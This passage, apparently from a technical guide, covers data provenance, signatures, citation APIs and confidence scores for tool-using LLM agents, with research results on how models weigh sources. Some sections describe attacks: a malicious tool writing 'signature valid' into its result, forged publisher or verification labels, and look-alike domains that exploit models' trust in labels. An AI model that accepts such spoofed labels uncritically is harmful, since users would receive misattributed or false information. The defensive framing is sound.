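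Even with SHA-256, someone who can replace both the file and the hash can avoid detection. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The stock system keeps the private key secret, and the tool's developer installs the public key in advance. In a common type of scheme, the stock system hashes the message $m$ and signs the hash:

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m))$$

The tool receives a message $m'$ and the signature $s$. It hashes the message itself and checks that

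$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m'), s) = \text{true}$$

An attacker who changes the message can compute a new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

### What a match proves

A matching hash shows that the bytes are the same as when someone computed the original hash. A valid signature also shows that someone with the private key signed them. The stock figure can still be wrong in several ways:

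- The count may be false. If the worker scanned a box twice, the system will sign the wrong number.
- The count may be old. Monday's signature is still valid on Friday.
- The count may be irrelevant. A properly signed count for another part will also pass the check.

The stock system can reduce the last two risks by including the part number, site and time of the count in the signed message. Software can then check that the part number and site match the request and that the count is no older than permitted.

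*Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, a proposed internet specification (Bondar, 2026), uses the term "semantic laundering" for data that seems as trustworthy as the tool that returned it, whatever its actual source. A signature can add to this problem. If a stock-data tool copies a figure from an unofficial spreadsheet and signs the result, the signature proves only that the tool returned that figure. The original source should therefore sign the data, or the signed data should name that source.

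Hashes also change when only the formatting of the data changes. `{"available": 142}` and `{"available":142}` contain the same data, but their hashes differ because the first has an extra space. If a harness reformats or shortens a result, the original hash can't be used to check the new text, so the check has to happen before those changes.

Software has to do the checking because a language model cannot reliably compute SHA-256 by generating text. The algorithm requires many exact operations on bits, and one mistake gives a completely different hash. A model could also write "signature valid" without checking anything, and a malicious tool could put the same words in its result. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends structured source information that a separate program can check, because text annotations can be fabricated. For the stock agent, the harness should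 run the check, block a result that fails, and report the outcome in a field that the tool can't write to, so the model doesn't need the 64-digit hash.

### OpenLineage, C2PA and where records get lost

Unlike PROV, which is a general model, OpenLineage is an open standard for data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and transform data. When the nightly export starts and finishes, it can send a lineage server events that identify the job, the particular run, and the datasets it read and wrote. These events help engineers find which tables a failed export affected.

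Under the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard for images, video and other media, a camera or editing program attaches a manifest to a file. The manifest contains statements about how the file was made or changed, a hash that ties these statements to the content, and a signature. If someone edits the file later, the editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one.

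| | PROV | OpenLineage | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Entities, activities and responsible agents in any field | Runs of data jobs, with their input and output datasets | How a device or program made or edited a media file |
| Who signs it | No one, unless the user adds a signature | No one, unless the user adds a signature | The device, program or publisher, using a certificate |
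| Where it gets lost | The wrapper copies the value without its record | The record is on a lineage server that the stock query doesn't contact | A program saves the file without the manifest, or the harness gives the model only the image |

Suppose a customer sends the stock agent a photo of a damaged part. Resizing the photo usually removes its manifest, so if the harness resizes photos before the model receives them, software has to check the manifest before that step and report the result to the model as text. A missing manifest isn't evidence of forgery, since many ordinary programs remove manifests.

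Agents can lose the record too, for instance when one summarises a result for another. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines a test for this. An agent's output passes if it is valid JSON with a claim, keeps the support status, source and evidence that the agent received, and correctly updates the claim's history. The test scores each agent separately, so losses can add up along the chain even when each score is high. If each of four agents independently kept 95% of records intact, only about 81% would survive all four. The harness can avoid this loss by storing the records outside the text that the models rewrite.

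### Influence and support in an agent's run

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, first posted June 2026) applies provenance to an agent's whole run. It describes execution provenance as a graph of everything the agent read, did and produced, with typed links between the items. Evidence tracing keeps only the links that show whether evidence supports, contradicts or contributes content to a claim, decision or action.

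This separates what influenced a claim from what supports it. If the stock agent has a false memory from an earlier session that the supplier always has plenty of a part, that memory may cause it to promise 120 units. The execution graph should record the influence, even though the memory does not justify the promise. Wang and colleagues mark a link as only a candidate when content flowed from a source to a claim but nobody recorded whether the source supports the claim.

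Depending on the system, a person may use provenance records to audit a run, or a program may use them to block an action. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found few systems that combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as safety and debugging. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to outcome, and few works report records that reveal tampering. The survey measures what existing work covers, not whether provenance improves agents. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting papers and had no independent second person classify them, so they may have missed relevant systems.

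### Checking an answer against its sources

*ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that use MCP tools, stores a tool identifier, a source identifier and the complete output for every result. A checking program reads these records after the agent has drafted its answer.

It looks for claims that are supported by one source but credited to another. In the paper's example, an answer states that, according to a patient's chart, the drug empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint. A published trial may support the claim, but the chart does not. A program that pools all the evidence would accept it. ProvenanceGuard works in five steps:

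1. Split the answer into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, choose the source whose text is closest in meaning.
3. Estimate whether that source supports the claim, with stricter checks for values such as numbers and dates.
4. Compare the chosen source with the one that the answer names or implies.
5. Block the answer if any claim fails.

Alvarez and colleagues tested the support check on 361 claims from 40 runs of a medical agent. It blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. MiniCheck, which does not use source identity, did almost as well overall, and the difference was not statistically significant. The identifiers also let ProvenanceGuard trace a claim to a particular source. It chose the right source for 85.8% of claims when there were at most two candidates. Accuracy fell to 50.3% on a harder set with many similar sources.

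The program also detected all 50 source swaps that the researchers added to answers. Each was a single explicit swap between the patient's records and the medical literature, so subtler errors may be harder to detect. The original runs contained too little mixing of sources to estimate how often agents make this mistake.

ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of the 281 answers in the full set and sent them to a repair step. All 173 passed afterwards, but in 144 cases the repair had replaced unverified content with a cautious reply that contained no claims. ProvenanceGuard also checked the repaired answers, so passing isn't independent evidence that they were correct or useful.

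False alarms also affect a checker that compares an agent's statements with receipts for its tool calls. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the checker caught 96% of hazards in 60 live runs but flagged 38% of the sound runs.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes another system called ProvenanceGuard, which checks actions instead of answers. It tests whether the user's request, the tool documentation and earlier results justify a proposed tool call. On one benchmark, its error rate on runs with unjustified actions was 2.1%, compared with 44.3% for a model that judged the actions directly. On another, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%.

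Either system might allow a promise based on an old stock count. The figure 142 is in the stock tool's result, so a claim or action that uses it has a traceable source. Alvarez and colleagues state that they do not try to prove that a source is correct.

### Linking claims to the steps behind them

The first ProvenanceGuard has to guess which source a claim came from, because the answer contains no source identifiers. An agent can instead add a reference as it writes each claim. *TRACER* (2026) requires the model to identify the tool call behind each sentence and quote the supporting text from that call's result.

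*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot agent that analyses visits to a shopping site and uses references to show people how it reached a number. Its tools record each calculation, with its filters and intermediate results, in a table, and the agent tags each claim with the identifiers of the relevant values.

For example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their carts. The tag refers to two values, the 67.3% who added an item and the 36% who reached the checkout, with a minus sign between them. When the reader points at the claim, a panel shows the filters and the subtraction, which makes clear that the percentage is of all South African mobile users, not only those who added an item.

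Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants saw ten claims with these citations, with program code, or with no explanation, and rated each claim's accuracy from −3 to +3. All the claims were correct in the first experiment, but four were wrong in the second.

| Claims | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
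| Correct, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

For correct claims, citations and code both raised the ratings, with no significant difference between them. For wrong claims, citations lowered the ratings far more than code did, but only the citation version marked wrong claims and the conflicting values in red. Participants may have responded to the red marking without following the steps, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found the errors from the provenance alone. Law and colleagues also note that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions.

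## Source identifiers and citations from retrieval tools

The shopping-site chatbot could cite its numbers because its tools gave every value an identifier. A retrieval tool, which searches documents and returns passages, can do the same for text. Suppose a customer asks the parts supplier how long a bearing lasts, and the agent's search tool returns this passage from Northgate, an invented manufacturer:

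```json
{
  "id": "northgate-pr-0612",
  "url": "https://northgate.example/press/0612",
  "title": "New B40 bearing",
  "publisher": "Northgate Bearings",
  "published": "2026-06-12",
  "revised": "2026-07-03",
  "version": 2,
  "location": "paragraph 3",
  "text": "The B40 has a rated life of 8,000 hours."
}
```

The identifier stays the same if the page moves or its title changes, so the agent can fetch the document again later. The revision date and version show which text the passage came from. The location lets a person or a program find the sentence without reading the whole page. A tool can't always supply all of these fields, since many web pages name no author and some show a date that changes whenever the site rebuilds them. When a tool has no reliable value for a field, it should leave the field empty rather than guess.

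### Three passages from one press release

Now suppose the search returns three other passages instead. A trade magazine, a news site and a distributor's blog all state that the B40 lasts 12,000 hours. If the tool returned only the text, the agent would seem to have three confirmations. With the addresses, it can check them:

1. The agent opens the three pages. Each one links to Northgate's press release of 12 June as the basis for its figure.
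2. It records the release's identifier as the origin of all three passages and counts them as one source.
3. It fetches the release and gets version 2, in which Northgate has corrected the figure to 8,000 hours.
4. It tells the customer 8,000 hours and cites version 2.

Three sources that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong at once only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are faithful copies of the same release.

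The tool could do the grouping itself, which would be useful because repetition easily sways models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, building or event, one from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models tended to favour the agency's version. When the user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured the user's version, and answer probabilities shifted by 30.0 points on average. When a single table came from two users who agreed, the models still favoured the agency's version, and the average shift was only 6.2 points.

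Telling the models not to let repetition influence their choice helped, but usually did not restore their original preference. A retrieval tool should therefore merge the three bearing passages into one and list the pages that contain it. The effect of repetition may be smaller in ordinary agent work, since these models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first.

### How citations reach the answer

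Some model APIs have a special format for retrieved passages. In Anthropic's *Search results*, each result needs a source, a title and one or more blocks of text. The source can be a web address or any other stable string. The format has no field for a date, version or publisher, so a tool author has to put these in the source string, title or text.

When the developer turns citations on, Claude returns its answer in pieces, and each piece can include the source, title, cited text and position of the blocks it draws on. Claude can only cite whole blocks, so if the tool sends a page as one block, every citation returns the entire page.

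If a tool result contains any search-result block, it can't contain blocks of other types. A completeness warning, such as a notice that one index did not respond, therefore has to go inside a search result, where Claude may cite it as if it were part of the source.

Anthropic's *Citations*, which covers whole documents, explains that the model writes each citation in a standard internal format and the API converts it into the quoted text and its position. Anthropic adds in its example code that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. The software therefore handles the quotation and its location, but the model decides which passage supports which claim. If the release gives 8,000 hours at half load and the answer gives 8,000 hours at full load, the citation can still be valid in form.

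Whether a response includes citations also depends on the model. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations. A program that extracts values from a document should check that each value has a citation, because the API does not guarantee a citation for every value.

Other interfaces leave more to the developer. OpenAI's *Web search* returns an answer with the URLs it cites, along with a record of what the model did, such as searching, opening a page or looking for text within it. Each citation marks the part of the answer that used the source, so a reader still has to find the relevant sentence on the page. For a developer's own tools, OpenAI suggests prompting the model to write citation markers, which can include line numbers. The model produces those numbers itself, so a program has to check that the lines exist and contain the right text.

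| Citation | Position in the source | Position in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, search results | Range of text blocks, with their text | The piece of text that carries the citation |
| OpenAI, web search | None, only the page's address and title | First and last character |
| OpenAI, prompted markers | Line numbers, if the prompt asks for them | Where the model puts the marker |
| xAI, inline citations turned off | None | None |

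In the last case, the list contains sources that the search encountered. A page on it may have contributed nothing to the answer.

### Citation accuracy

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, the quotation is not where the citation places it, or the passage does not support the claim. Software can rule out the first two errors by generating the quotation from stored text. It is harder to check whether the passage supports the claim, as ProvenanceGuard's false alarms showed.

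*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) judges that invented and misattributed references are becoming less common as models improve, although they have not disappeared. Anthropic reports that its citation feature had higher recall and precision than methods that rely on prompting. The first claim is based on a reading of other studies and the second on a company's tests of its own product, so neither settles how often current agents cite passages that don't support their claims.

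*Curated retrieval versus open web search* also points out that a system can cite flawlessly and still rely on an untrustworthy source. In the bearing example, an agent that cites the trade magazine for the 12,000-hour figure has quoted it correctly, even if the magazine is unreliable.

### Whether models weigh sources

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) examined the influence of a text's relevance and style. Schuster and colleagues note that it did not consider who the evidence came from. More recent experiments change the source label and keep the text the same.

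In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and research papers. They first identified which websites each model tended to prefer or avoid. Then they paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the source labels. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often models chose an item when it carried the preferred label. The medians are calculated from the 12 published values.

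| Type of search | Smallest effect | Median | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Hotels | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Research papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

A model that ignored labels would score about zero. All 36 differences were positive, and only three, all for hotels, were not statistically significant.

A model's preference for certain sites can outweigh the quality of the item. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items from ordinary searches in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. These items also differed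 in other ways, so the label swap is clearer evidence that the label itself has an effect.

Some of this behaviour is sensible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different journal names to papers with equivalent content. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They handled other credentials less consistently. For example, they often treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as signs of different prestige, although the two phrases give the same information. The way a tool words a publisher's age may therefore change how a model reacts to it.

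A source's stated reliability also affects how much models rely on it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models exam questions they could answer correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed that sentence more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. An answer from a lookup tool was especially influential.

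The models differed greatly in how readily they adopted a source's answer. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer of a supposedly reliable source in 27% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 98%. A credibility score in a tool result might therefore have little effect on one model's answer and almost determine another's.

Models can also judge sources without a score. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rank websites by authority, measured by PageRank, which counts links from other important pages. The models generally did worse when they saw text from the page as well as its domain name. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation with the PageRank ranking fell from 0.74 to 0.56 in one version of the test. In the same study, keeping only the documents a model had rated most authoritative improved answers to 120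 yes/no questions. However, PageRank measures prominence, and a prominent site can be wrong.

Asking a model to consider trustworthiness may achieve much less than filtering does. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed its documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The difference may be because filtering removes the weak documents, while an assessment leaves them in the prompt, but the two tests used different models and questions.

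### Knowledge-as-Skill

A company that runs its own document collection can attach source information before any search takes place. Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, proposes a collection that an agent can browse like a set of folders. A guide at the top describes what the collection covers, and an index in each folder describes every document in one sentence. Each document starts with a header, which the agent should read before it decides whether to read the rest. Adapted to the bearing, Wu's example would look like this:

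```yaml
type: Product data
title: B40 bearing
description: Rated life, load limits and dimensions
sources:
  - title: northgate-pr-0612, version 2
generated:
  by: agent:mdconvert
  at: 2026-08-14T00:00:00Z
verified:
  by: human:parts-team
  at: 2026-08-15T00:00:00Z
stale_after: 2027-02-14T00:00:00Z
```

The header lists the program that wrote the document separately from the people who checked it. This helps because building the document involves automatic conversion, which can introduce errors. The `stale_after` date is only a prediction, like a freshness lifetime in HTTP. If Northgate publishes version 3 in October, the document will look fresh until February unless the agent compares the version in `sources` with the current release.

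Wu tested the whole design on 200 customer-support questions about Wix, a website-building service. A model scored the answers, and Wu compared the results with published figures for a similar system, Corpus2Skill.

| Measure | Knowledge-as-Skill | Corpus2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answer | 0.889 | 0.767 |
| Coverage of the needed evidence | 0.816 | 0.708 |
| Support from the documents read | 0.810 | 0.859 |
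| Average number of turns | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The two systems used different models and prompts, so Wu treats the comparison as a source of hypotheses. The test shows that an agent can answer questions from such a collection. However, no experiment removed the header or any of its fields, so the benefit of recording a verifier or an expiry date is untested.

### Forged labels and unearned trust

Anyone can write "verified by the parts team" in a header, and a web page can name any organization as its publisher. Since models respond strongly to labels, a false one could make a bad passage more persuasive than it would be with no label. One of Anthropic's code samples passes the model a document with the note "This is a trustworthy document," which the developer supplies and the model can't check.

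Software can write the source label using the address it fetched, rather than relying on what the page claims about itself. The address is the most influential part of the label. Song and colleagues found that in nine of 11 models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the effect of revealing the source. An attacker can still register an address that resembles a trusted one. Khan and colleagues warn of such impersonation because models tend to give similar-looking names similar trust. They also found that a model can trust the same source less when it is identified differently. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when shown the name, but in 53% when shown the organisation's handle on the social network X. A tool can avoid both problems by matching the exact address against a list of known publishers and returning the publisher's standard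 name. For stronger protection, the publisher can sign the document.

Ranking documents by source type doesn't protect against forged metadata. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this method against planted low-credibility documents, but only where the metadata correctly identifies them. It doesn't test the method against an attacker who can change the metadata.

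Models can also trust genuine labels too much. Song and colleagues trained three models on product choices in which an invented shop's label appeared on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good. Telling models to disregard the source does little to counter such habits. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any news source, the instruction barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it.

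Supplying missing facts works better in some cases. When product descriptions lacked a price that the user had asked about, models sometimes assumed that a favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products made models choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points depending on the model. Telling the models that the other shop was usually cheap also reduced the preference, by 7.4 to 22.5 points. But this only replaces one assumption with another, and the developer has to know which shop the model tends to avoid. A harness could also hide the source while the model compares products and keep the identifier for later steps. Hiding the source weakened the preference in Song and colleagues' experiments, but it would be a poor choice when facts conflict, because the source is often the best reason to believe one version.

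Making a model more sceptical in general can also make it reject reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that warned models against deferring to the user, the models also adopted fewer answers from reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated across the frontier models (0.87). A more selective approach is to replace verdicts such as "trustworthy" with facts that software can check. For the bearing, the label could be "manufacturer's press release, version 2, fetched today from northgate.example".

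## Confidence scores from search, text recognition and speech recognition

Software often can't check whether a program read a scanned page or transcribed a phone message correctly, so such programs usually attach a confidence score to their output. Suppose a customer returns a bearing to the parts supplier and sends a scanned form with the account number for the refund. An optical character recognition (OCR) program turns the scan into text, and the agent receives a 20-character account number with the field `confidence: 0.99`. Even with a score that high, it may not be safe to pay the refund to that account.

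### What each score measures

A keyword-search score measures how well the words of a document match the query. BM25, a common formula, adds a contribution for each query word that appears in the document. A word contributes more if it appears often in this document and in few others. The total has no fixed upper limit and tends to grow with the length of the query, so a score of 20 for one query may indicate a worse match than a score of 14 for another.

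A vector search compares meaning. A model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the search typically ranks passages by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Both kinds of search score rank results, but neither gives the chance that a result is relevant or true. A similarity of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of either. Two passages that give the B40 bearing's life as 12,000 hours and 8,000 hours would have almost the same similarity to the customer's question, although only one is right. The scores still carry some information. In *GRADE* (2025), which studies questions that need several passages, the lowest similarity among the passages correlated with whether a model answered correctly. In four of six comparisons, the correlation was at least as strong as for the two averages tested, presumably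 because one missing passage is enough to spoil an answer.

OCR confidence is closer to a probability. The program estimates how likely each character is at each position and reports the probability of the one it chose. *RaV-IDP* (2026) points out that such scores measure the output against the model's own probabilities, not the original document. If a smudge makes a 3 look exactly like an 8, the wrong reading can get a high score.

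Speech recognisers also produce probabilities for small pieces of text, which other software combines. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a package for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, that averages the scores of the pieces in each word or sentence. A recogniser can also return alternative transcripts, such as "send fifty" and "send fifteen", and the right words are often among them. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (Everson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a word error rate of 19.4% for the recogniser's first choice and 12.8% for the most accurate transcript on its list. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

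Word scores can't be used to detect a word the recogniser left out. If a customer says "do not ship" and the transcript reads "do ship", both remaining words may have high scores. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, had to exclude 7,489 such omissions when they tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. For the words that did have scores, they chose the threshold for each transcript that best separated errors from correct words. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the words below the threshold were wrong, and these made up 36% to 64% of all the errors. A live tool would probably do worse, because the researchers set each threshold already knowing which words were wrong. The average threshold also ranged from 0.55 for one recogniser to 0.94 for another, so an agent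 can't apply the same threshold to every speech tool.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of cases that prove correct. Of all the characters with a confidence of 0.99, for example, 99% should be right. To measure this, a researcher sorts $n$ readings into $m$ bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. For each bin $B_i$, the researcher compares the share of correct readings, $\text{acc}(B_i)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_i)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of readings in each bin:

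$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose an OCR program reads 1,000 words. Its confidence scores average 0.99 for 900 of the words, and 97% of those words are correct. Its scores average 0.85 for the other 100, and 60% of those are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

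*Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of six OCR systems on four collections of receipts, forms and similar documents.

| OCR system | Type | ECE across the four collections (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Textract | Commercial | 1.1–3.0 |
| Microsoft Document Intelligence | Commercial | 1.4–3.0 |
| Google OCR | Commercial | 2.3–3.6 |
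| DocTR | Open-source | 2.5–5.4 |
| EasyOCR | Open-source | 10.3–17.4 |
| PaddleOCR | Open-source | 11.5–22.6 |

The ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Google's highest value, 3.6 points, came from a collection in which Google misread 1.2% of the text boxes. If it had given every box a confidence of 1.00, the ECE would have been 1.2 points, so most of the 3.6 points must come from scores that were too low. An agent that relied on these scores would recheck more often than necessary.

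A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. A program that gives every word a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95% of them right has an ECE of zero, but a reader can't use its scores to decide which words to check.

A developer can recalibrate scores by fitting a correction to readings with known answers. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) did this for a system that predicts whether a language model has extracted a value correctly from a document, and reduced the ECE by up to 83%. The system's most important input was the OCR confidence of the area that contained the value. But a correction fitted to clean scans may not work on crumpled ones. Kuhn and colleagues note that confidence tends to become less accurate as recognition gets worse.

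### When to recheck an account number

If each of the 20 characters in the account number has a 0.99 chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that the whole number is right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

So if errors are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one wrong character. They may not be, since one fold in the paper can spoil several characters. The chance that the whole number is right can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever occur in the same number, to 99%, if errors always occur together. Poor calibration can matter more. If characters with a score of 0.99 are really right 97% of the time, the chance that the whole number is right falls to 54%, assuming independent errors.

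A tool that reports 0.99 for the whole number has probably averaged the character scores, which hides the problem:

| Character scores | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Nineteen at 1.00, one at 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the product of the scores estimates the chance that the whole number is right. A field called `confidence` should therefore come with a description of how the tool combined the scores.

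Whether to recheck also depends on the cost of a mistake. If $p$ is the chance of an error, $L$ the loss it would cause and $C$ the cost of a check, a check that finds every error pays when

$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose a refund to the wrong account costs the supplier $50 and a check costs $1. The expected loss is 0.18 × $50, or about $9, so the agent should recheck. A check that found only half of the errors would still be worth it. The break-even point is a 2% chance of error, which for 20 characters means a confidence of about 0.999 per character. If a mistake cost only $4, the expected loss would be about 73 cents, and the agent should skip the check.

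This rule requires a probability, so a BM25 score or a cosine similarity isn't suitable. It also requires the size of the loss, which the OCR tool doesn't have. The tool should report the probability of an error and leave the decision to the harness, which can do the arithmetic, or to the agent.

### Speech scores in prompts

In most experiments that give recognition scores to language models, the model corrects a transcript or uses it to answer a question. Unlike an agent, the model can't listen again or ask the speaker.

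Everson and colleagues tested prompts that included alternative words on 4,800 spoken questions about written paragraphs. Where the speech recogniser was unsure, the prompt listed the options with a separator, as in "how many total yards did denver game|gain?" These prompts also explained the separator. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave exactly the right answer.

| Transcript in the prompt | No worked example | One worked example |
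|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's first choice only | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All alternatives | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| Only alternatives with a probability of at least 0.3 | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Correct transcript | 42.5% | 47.9% |

Alternatives lowered accuracy without a worked example and raised it slightly with one. A smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, did worse with them even when it had an example. Alternatives could also lead to a wrong answer when the recogniser's first choice was perfect. For one question, the first choice was "what do these teachers not do?", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "teach by rote". When "knocked" and "knock" were included as alternatives to "not", the model answered "knock".

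Naderi and colleagues used confidence scores to limit what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could change in Whisper transcripts. When GPT-3.5 corrected every sentence from the smallest Whisper model, the word error rate fell from 8.51% to 6.65%. When the prompt listed the low-confidence words and told the model to change only those, the rate fell to 7.55% at best. GPT-3.5 did worse with the list even when the threshold was so high that the list could include every word, so the restriction wasn't the only problem. The longer instructions may also have reduced accuracy.

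Software can instead send the model only the sentences that contain a low-confidence word. With this filter, GPT-4 cut the smallest Whisper model's error rate on test recordings from 8.13% to 5.65%. But it raised the largest model's rate from 2.78% to 3.21%, even though the filter held back almost half of the sentences. Most words in a good transcript are already correct, so GPT-4 has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones.

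These models are now old. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) put each word's confidence score in the prompt. In their example, the model receives "HOW[1.00] MANY[0.85] RAFELLES[0.61]" and should return "HOW MANY REFILLS". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 transcripts from people with Parkinson's disease, once with scores and once without. They tested both versions on two sets of recordings from the same project and on TORGO, a separate collection. All figures are word error rates.

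| Test set | No correction | Model without scores | Software filter by word score | Model with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared sentences | 15.64% | 4.69% | 4.55% | 4.95% |
| Individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.94% | 10.56% | 9.87% | 9.48% |
| TORGO | 10.83% | 20.01% | 10.73% | 10.58% |

On TORGO, the model without scores nearly doubled the error rate, while the model with scores lowered it by only a quarter of a point compared with leaving the transcript alone. A simple filter did almost as well. The scores seem to have helped mainly by preventing bad edits. For example, the model without scores changed a correct "TEASED" to "ASKED", while the model with scores kept the word, which had a score of 0.99. On the shared sentences, where correction worked well without scores, adding them made the result slightly worse.

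The results also depend on how the scores are computed. Hernandez and colleagues tried 12 methods and used the best ones in the comparison. When they applied the same models to TORGO transcripts from Whisper, whose output wasn't in the training data, only one of the 12 methods reduced the error rate. Error rates ranged from 8.51% to 15.40%, compared with 8.64% without correction. A model trained on one recogniser's scores may therefore misinterpret another's.

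Other recent work gives the model alternatives or leaves the choice to software. *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition* (2025) found that a language model performed poorly when told to choose among transcripts. Software that picked the transcript using the model's probabilities did much better, and adding the recogniser's probabilities improved the choice further. *DRA-HTR* (2026) gives a language model the 20 best readings of a handwritten line. Its prompt describes the ranking and percentages as "only a weak hint" and instructs the model to prefer a lower-ranked reading made of real words. That instruction is sensible for prose but does not help the model read an account number.

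### OCR scores and marked errors

Most research on OCR correction has not used confidence scores. Hemmer and colleagues explain that the usual competition datasets contain only the OCR text and a corrected version. They created their own data and added OCR confidence to BERT, a small language model that they trained to detect errors. In most cases this improved detection or made no difference, but for two combinations of OCR system and document collection it lowered the detection score by several points. The model flagged errors but did not correct them.

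The risk of damaging good text by correcting it is well documented. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on old books and newspapers in three languages. Without correction, 2.26% of characters were wrong. The best system, trained on a large amount of historical text, reduced this to 0.50%, and the best system without special training reached 1.06%. But one system raised the error rate on French texts from 1.76% to 1.85%, even though it improved far more passages than it damaged. Model size may matter, since *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that smaller models tended to add text instead of repairing it.

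One team in the competition used a separate model to identify words that were probably wrong, then listed them in the prompt as targets for correction. The system did worse with this list than without it. The team blamed a lack of training data, but the list may also have been inaccurate.

Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, removed that second possibility by marking the exact location of every error. Qwen3-8B then wrote replacements for the marked spans one at a time, and the error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. The marks did help when they were used to filter a finished rewrite. The same model rewrote the whole passage, software undid every change that didn't touch a marked span, and the result was better than the unfiltered rewrite.

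In practice nobody knows the exact locations, so Fonseca Cacho trained a small model to decide which changes to keep. It lowered the error rate of all five systems in the main test by 0.26 to 0.44 points, but raised the competition winner's error rate from 0.50% to 0.65% because it undid some good corrections. None of these correction experiments included an OCR program's own confidence scores in the language model's prompt, so the effect of including them remains unknown.

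### Search scores in prompts

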